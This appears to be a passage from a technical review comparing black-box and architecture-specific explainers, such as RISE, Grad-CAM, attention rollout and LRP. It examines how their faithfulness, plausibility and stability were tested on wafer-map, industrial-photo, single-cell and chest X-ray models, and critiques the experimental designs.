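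Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for the heads in Mamba-2 that handle boundary tokens, such as the start of a text. When they disabled the heads their probe selected, the model's success at finding a hidden fact fell from 30 out of 30 to none. Yet a different set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on the model's predictions just after the start of a text. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

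It is therefore risky to claim that a particular set of heads is *the* mechanism. The recall experiments of Arora and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they restore the whole activation at one position, which tests only whether information about the key has arrived there, not which components carried it.

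## Comparing generic and tailored explainers on the same networks

Editing a network requires looking inside it, but someone who only wants to know which parts of an input mattered could use either a model-agnostic or an architecture-specific explainer. The obvious way to choose is to run both on the same network and test how they rank those parts. Many of the tests described so far included only one kind. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested both, but on images rather than text or event histories.

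### Four networks that inspect silicon wafers

A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and a wafer map shows which chips passed a test and which failed. The pattern of failures, such as a ring around the edge or a long scratch, helps engineers work out what went wrong in production. The networks in the audit sort maps of 64 by 64 pixels into nine classes, one of which means "no pattern".

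Jia and colleagues propose what they call the native-readout hypothesis: an explainer is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations that the network uses to decide. They trained four networks that differ in these operations:

- DenseNet121 is a convolutional network without attention.
- ResNet18 with CBAM is a convolutional network with extra modules that strengthen some channels and regions.
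- ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer with 256 patches, each of which can attend to all the others.
- Swin-Tiny is a transformer whose patches attend only to others in the same small window. Neighbouring patches merge from one stage to the next, so the grid gets coarser.

For ViT, they used attention rollout through all 12 layers and took the row for the class token, an extra token whose final vector the classifier uses. Under their hypothesis, this is the most direct explainer of the set, because attention carries information from the patches to that token.

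The other networks got Grad-CAM. A late layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM weights every feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class score over that map, adds them up and drops the negative values:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

It then stretches the result to the size of the image. Jia and colleagues consider this less direct because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

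RISE, the masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, served as the black-box control for all four networks. It draws $N$ random grids of 8 by 8 zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly into masks and multiplies the image by each one. If $p_k$ is the probability of the predicted class under mask $k$, and $m_k(u)$ is the value of that mask at pixel $u$, the pixel's score is

$$\frac{p_1\,m_1(u) + p_2\,m_2(u) + \dots + p_N\,m_N(u)}{N}$$

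RISE gives a pixel a high score if the network tends to remain confident when that pixel is visible. The audit used 4,000 masks per image, which required 4,000 runs of the network, while rollout needs one. If the networks' scores differed because of their tailored explainers, the differences should shrink when RISE explains all the networks.

### What the audit found

The main measure was a deletion test that sets pixels to zero in order of importance, so lower scores are better. Over three training runs, ViT with rollout averaged 0.211. With Grad-CAM, Swin averaged 0.432, ResNet 0.495 and DenseNet 0.525. The table shows one training run of each network, with 198 images, because the controls used only that run.

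| Network | Tailored explainer | Random pixel order | RISE | Tailored explainer, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (rollout) | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin (Grad-CAM) | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet (Grad-CAM) | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet (Grad-CAM) | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

RISE beat every tailored explainer by a wide margin, and with it the differences between networks nearly disappeared. Grad-CAM did no better than ranking pixels at random on the two convolutional networks. Its maps for ResNet showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

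The random order may be a hard baseline for Grad-CAM because it makes scattered holes, which Balasubramanian and Feizi found do more damage than compact ones. But if the holes alone determined the score, every ranking would score about the same. RISE scored 0.091 on the same ResNet, so better rankings than Grad-CAM's clearly existed.

Classification accuracy does not explain the results either. ViT was the weakest classifier, and the tailored explainers ranked in the same order on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly.

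### Does closeness to the network explain the ranking?

RISE did best without using any of a network's operations, so closeness to those operations cannot be what makes an explainer faithful in general. Jia and colleagues accept this and present their hypothesis as a guide to choosing an architecture-specific explainer for a given network, without promising that the chosen explainer will outperform a black-box one.

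Even for this narrower claim, the evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.211 and 0.432 suggests, because each network had its own tailored explainer and the main comparison cannot separate the explainer's effect from the network's. To separate them, the team also ran Grad-CAM on ViT, where it scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. They conclude that rollout's advantage comes from the explainer, not the network.

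Grad-CAM may have failed on ViT for a simpler reason. The team applied it to the last transformer layer, after which the classifier uses only the class token. The other tokens' outputs from that layer cannot affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero. If Grad-CAM used those outputs, its map would be blank, and the paper does show a blank map for this network. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer would have been a fairer test.

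Rolling attention out through all 12 layers, instead of using only the class token's attention in the last layer, improved the score from 0.367 to 0.211. Both methods read attention directly, so the improvement must come from following the computation further back.

Resolution also affects the comparison. Swin's last stage is a two-by-two grid, so Grad-CAM must rank 4,096 pixels from four numbers. Rollout has 256 numbers, and each RISE mask starts from 64. Jia and colleagues count coarseness as part of an explainer's distance from the network, but a coarse explainer can still be based on the right operations.

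They included Swin to test whether the choice of explainer depends on the type of architecture or only on the input to the final classifier. Swin is a transformer, but it has no class token and instead averages its last grid of features, much as a convolutional network does. Swin should therefore need the same explainer as ViT if the type of architecture matters, whereas Grad-CAM should suit it if only the classifier's input does.

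Swin's score was closer to those of the convolutional networks, and the team concludes that the reading step matters more. This is sensible advice for choosing an explainer, since standard rollout needs a path of attention from every patch to a class token, which Swin lacks. But the wafer result is weak evidence that Grad-CAM suits Swin, because Grad-CAM barely beat the random order (0.440 against 0.475).

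### A second dataset, with different winners

The case for Swin looks stronger on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products. The networks, pretrained on ordinary photographs, classified each product as defective or not. The audit used 200 photographs of defective products and one training run. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Network | Deletion, tailored | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, tailored | Insertion, RISE |
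|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (Grad-CAM) | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin (Grad-CAM) | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet (Grad-CAM) | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT (rollout) | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On the deletion test, Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin and both convolutional networks, while RISE beat rollout on ViT. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their view of Swin. But on the insertion test, the other method won for three of the four networks. The two tests agreed only for DenseNet, where the insertion scores were almost equal.

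The team suggests that RISE lost its lead because pretrained networks differ more in what they have learned. Finer masks did not help. In a check on 50 photographs, 16-by-16 masks raised RISE's deletion score on ViT to 0.989. The score is the average probability as the photograph is gradually removed, so a score that high means the network remained confident when almost nothing was left.

This is probably because a hole in a picture of a metal nut looks like damage. If every masked copy looks defective, the probability hardly depends on what RISE hides, and its scores are mostly noise. The deletion test is also unreliable here, because removing the real defect creates an artificial one.

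### When the test and the explainer hide pixels in the same way

RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, so RISE has already measured how the network's output changes under the kind of change the test makes. Grad-CAM and rollout use only the intact image. RISE therefore has an advantage on this test that is unrelated to its being a black-box method.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A network gives a wafer map a probability of 0.9 for "scratch", and the output changes as follows when an explainer alters one of two regions:

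| Change | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blur | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An explainer that zeroes pixels ranks A first, while one that blurs them ranks B first. Each ranking scores better on a deletion test that changes pixels the same way its explainer did. Both explainers describe the network correctly, but they measure its response to different changes.

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test for the tailored explainers with blurred pixels (last column of the wafer table). The ranking changed from ViT, Swin, ResNet, DenseNet to ResNet, DenseNet, ViT, Swin. They describe this as a reversal, although ViT still ranked above Swin and ResNet above DenseNet. They suggest that rollout did worse because it picks out small, sharp spots, and a blurred cluster of failed chips may still be recognisable as a cluster.

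The blurred test did not include RISE or a random order, so it is unknown how much of RISE's lead depends on the shared zeros, or whether any explainer beat chance under blurring.

A zero inside the disc makes a hole that no real wafer has, as the team acknowledges, though zeros can reasonably be defended for wafer maps because zero is the background value outside the disc. An engineer would probably rather know what the network would output if the failed chips had passed. Replacing "fail" with "pass" would keep the map realistic and better test whether the network relies on the defect.

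### Text classifiers in 2020

Running the same explainers on every architecture allows a cleaner comparison. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, using convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers on three tasks. The explainers included gradient-based methods, perturbation methods and surrogate models such as LIME. To test faithfulness, the team replaced from 0% to 100% of the words with a mask token, in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring words.

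Gradient-based explainers did best overall, across both tasks and architectures. This suggests that access to the network's derivatives helps, but it isn't evidence for tailoring, since the same gradient method runs on all three architectures.

The overall verdict also depends on measures other than faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues measured how well the explanations agreed with words that people had marked as important, and how well the scores indicated the model's confidence. They also checked whether explanations differ more between two models when the models' internal activations differ more. A black-box explainer is at a disadvantage on this measure because it gives the same explanation for any two models that compute the same function, however much their activations differ.

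### LRP on models of single cells

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) compared explainers on transformers that read a cell's gene activity. Cell2Sentence lists a cell's genes by name, most active first, and gives the list to a language model, here Pythia or Gemma 2. scGPT is a transformer built for gene data. A simple classifier on top of each model predicts the cell's type.

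The faithfulness score is again the area between the two removal curves, and higher is better.

| Explainer | scGPT | Pythia | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP rules | 5.140 | 1.283 | 0.945 |
| CP-LRP rules | 4.948 | 1.198 | 1.085 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.576 | 1.160 | 0.068 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.268 | −0.600 | −0.121 |
| Attention rollout | 0.885 | 0.017 | −0.002 |
| Random | −0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

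LRP scored highest on all three models, although the better set of LRP rules varied by model. Integrated Gradients came close on Pythia but did far worse than random on scGPT.

Rollout, the best tailored explainer in the wafer audit, did no better than chance on the two language models. This is a problem for the native-readout hypothesis, because rollout reads attention as directly in these models as in a vision transformer. The hypothesis could be defended by arguing that LRP is closer to the model's computation, since it follows every operation and not only attention, but it would then need a definition of closeness that settles such cases before anyone sees the scores.

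Using the area between two curves reduces the effect of unrealistic inputs. If gaps in the gene list lower both curves by the same amount, wherever the gaps are, the area between the curves stays the same. This doesn't help if one explainer's ranking produces gaps that disrupt the model's output more than another's, and it doesn't remove the advantage of an explainer that uses the same kind of removal as the test. No explainer in this table had that advantage, because none works from queries alone. The table therefore shows that LRP is the best of the explainers with internal access, but it doesn't compare LRP with a black-box explainer.

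Another experiment in the same paper compares LRP with a black-box check. The team trained a model to predict how turning one gene up or down changes a cell's gene activity, using simulated cells whose true regulatory links are known. They used LRP to measure how much each prediction relied on the input that names the altered gene. For the black-box check, they removed this input and recorded how the predictions changed. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.81, and both sets matched the true regulatory links about equally well.

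The results differed when the team looked at the altered gene's own activity in the unaltered cell. LRP found direct links somewhat more often than chance, while masking the gene stayed close to chance. The team compared both methods with the simulated cell, which the model had learned only in part, so even an explainer that described the model perfectly would have missed the links the model had not learned. LRP's better result therefore does not necessarily mean that it described the model better.

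LRP did seem to detect learning earlier. After five rounds of training, its scores for the input naming the altered gene matched known links better than in untrained models, but the changes in the model's predictions did not. After 20 rounds, both did. This early signal might be useful to developers, though Rezaei Jafari and colleagues caution that neither set of scores could reliably distinguish a gene's direct targets from other genes that responded strongly.

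### Comparing explanations with where people look

*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, from October 2026, covers a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a vision version of Mamba. It evaluates explanations against human gaze, recorded while people looked at photographs of birds and faces and while one radiologist read chest X-rays. Each network again has its own explainers. The convolutional network, ResNet-50, has several, including Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's output when only the region that map highlights is visible.

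| Network and explainer | Birds, correlation | Faces, correlation | X-rays, correlation | X-rays, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer, a form of LRP | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 |

On X-rays, Mamba's overlap with the radiologist's gaze was the highest in the study, but the correlation was almost zero. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* interprets this as looking in the right place with the wrong intensity. But two maps spread thinly over most of the image would produce similar numbers, so the high overlap may be a poor guide to where Mamba found its evidence. Mamba was also the least accurate of the fully described networks on this task, at 64%, compared with 81% for the standard vision transformer.

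Agreement with gaze tests an explanation's plausibility. When the team froze most of the vision transformer during training, its overlap with the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. On the X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM changed the overlap by 0.19 for the same ResNet. Someone comparing architectures with only one explainer for each could easily mistake a difference of that size for a difference between the architectures.

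The low scores for Mamba may also partly reflect how the team applied MambaLRP. The paper describes the method as assigning all the relevance of a gated product to the signal and none to the gate. The original MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between the two, and its developers found that assigning it all to the signal lowered faithfulness on Mamba. If the code follows the paper's description, the study tested a weaker explainer than the original MambaLRP.

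### Stability belongs to a pair

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make a similar argument about stability. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared the explanations from epochs 8 and 19. To rule out changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. They measured stability by dividing the area that both explanation maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights.

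They used two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight based on higher-order gradients.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under the other method, even though the two methods are closely related. A developer could therefore make InceptionV3 look better by reporting only LayerCAM. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and they want regulators to require makers of medical devices to specify which explainer they use.

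Elangovan and Ting argue that a developer can't simply choose the method that suits the network and test its stability, because there is no agreed procedure for matching methods to networks. The single-cell results support this argument, since a rule that assigned rollout to transformers would have picked an explainer that did no better than chance on two of the three models.

Another objection is that different methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and argue that it is why a claim about stability has to name the method. That seems right, but it weakens their advice to prefer networks such as DenseNet201, whose stability score hardly depends on the method, because two methods can give similar scores and different maps. LayerCAM could highlight one part of the lung at both points in training and Grad-CAM++ another, and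 the network would still score as stable under both.

Stability may not be desirable here, because the networks continued to learn between the two epochs. A network can reach the same correct answer for new reasons, and if it does, a faithful explainer should produce a different map. The experiment cannot separate real changes in the network from instability in the explainer.

The wafer audit shows that a deletion score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, as well as on the network and the explainer. Changing any one of the three can change which explainer ranks higher.

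### What carries over to sequence models

RISE's success on wafers and LRP's success on cells do not settle whether black-box explainers are enough for language models, because the wafer audit did not test sequence models and the cell-type comparison had no black-box explainer. The results do count against the belief that reading a network's internals makes an explanation faithful, since Rollout and Grad-CAM both read internals and both sometimes did no better than chance.

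Closer evidence comes from the insertion and deletion tests on text transformers, where SLALOM tied with KernelSHAP in the insertion test on film reviews. In the same set of tests, KernelSHAP beat a version of LRP on all four averages. However, KernelSHAP removes words to calculate its scores, so it may have had the same kind of advantage as RISE. There is less evidence for state space models, because the original tests of MambaLRP compared it only with explainers that use the network's internals.

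RISE may also work less well on sequences. Its coarse masks work on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or defect and can be hidden together. In a sentence, neighbours such as "not" and "good" may need separate scores, and a word may depend on another several hundred words earlier. To show which word mattered in a long document, RISE would need much finer masks and many more queries, since larger blocks would not separate individual words.

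Removing part of the input is also harder to define for sequences, and the same replacement can affect each architecture differently. A difference in deletion scores between an LSTM and a transformer could therefore come from which inputs the networks rely on, from the explainers, or from how the networks respond to the replacements.

None of these comparisons directly tested whether black-box explainers miss behaviour that comes from the architecture. A direct test would require networks in which such behaviour is known in advance, like the LSTMs that Arras and colleagues trained to add and subtract marked numbers. Researchers could run both kinds of explainer on these networks, changing inputs only in ways that leave a valid sequence, such as replacing one marked number with another. They could then compare the explainers' scores with the known answer, without a removal test.
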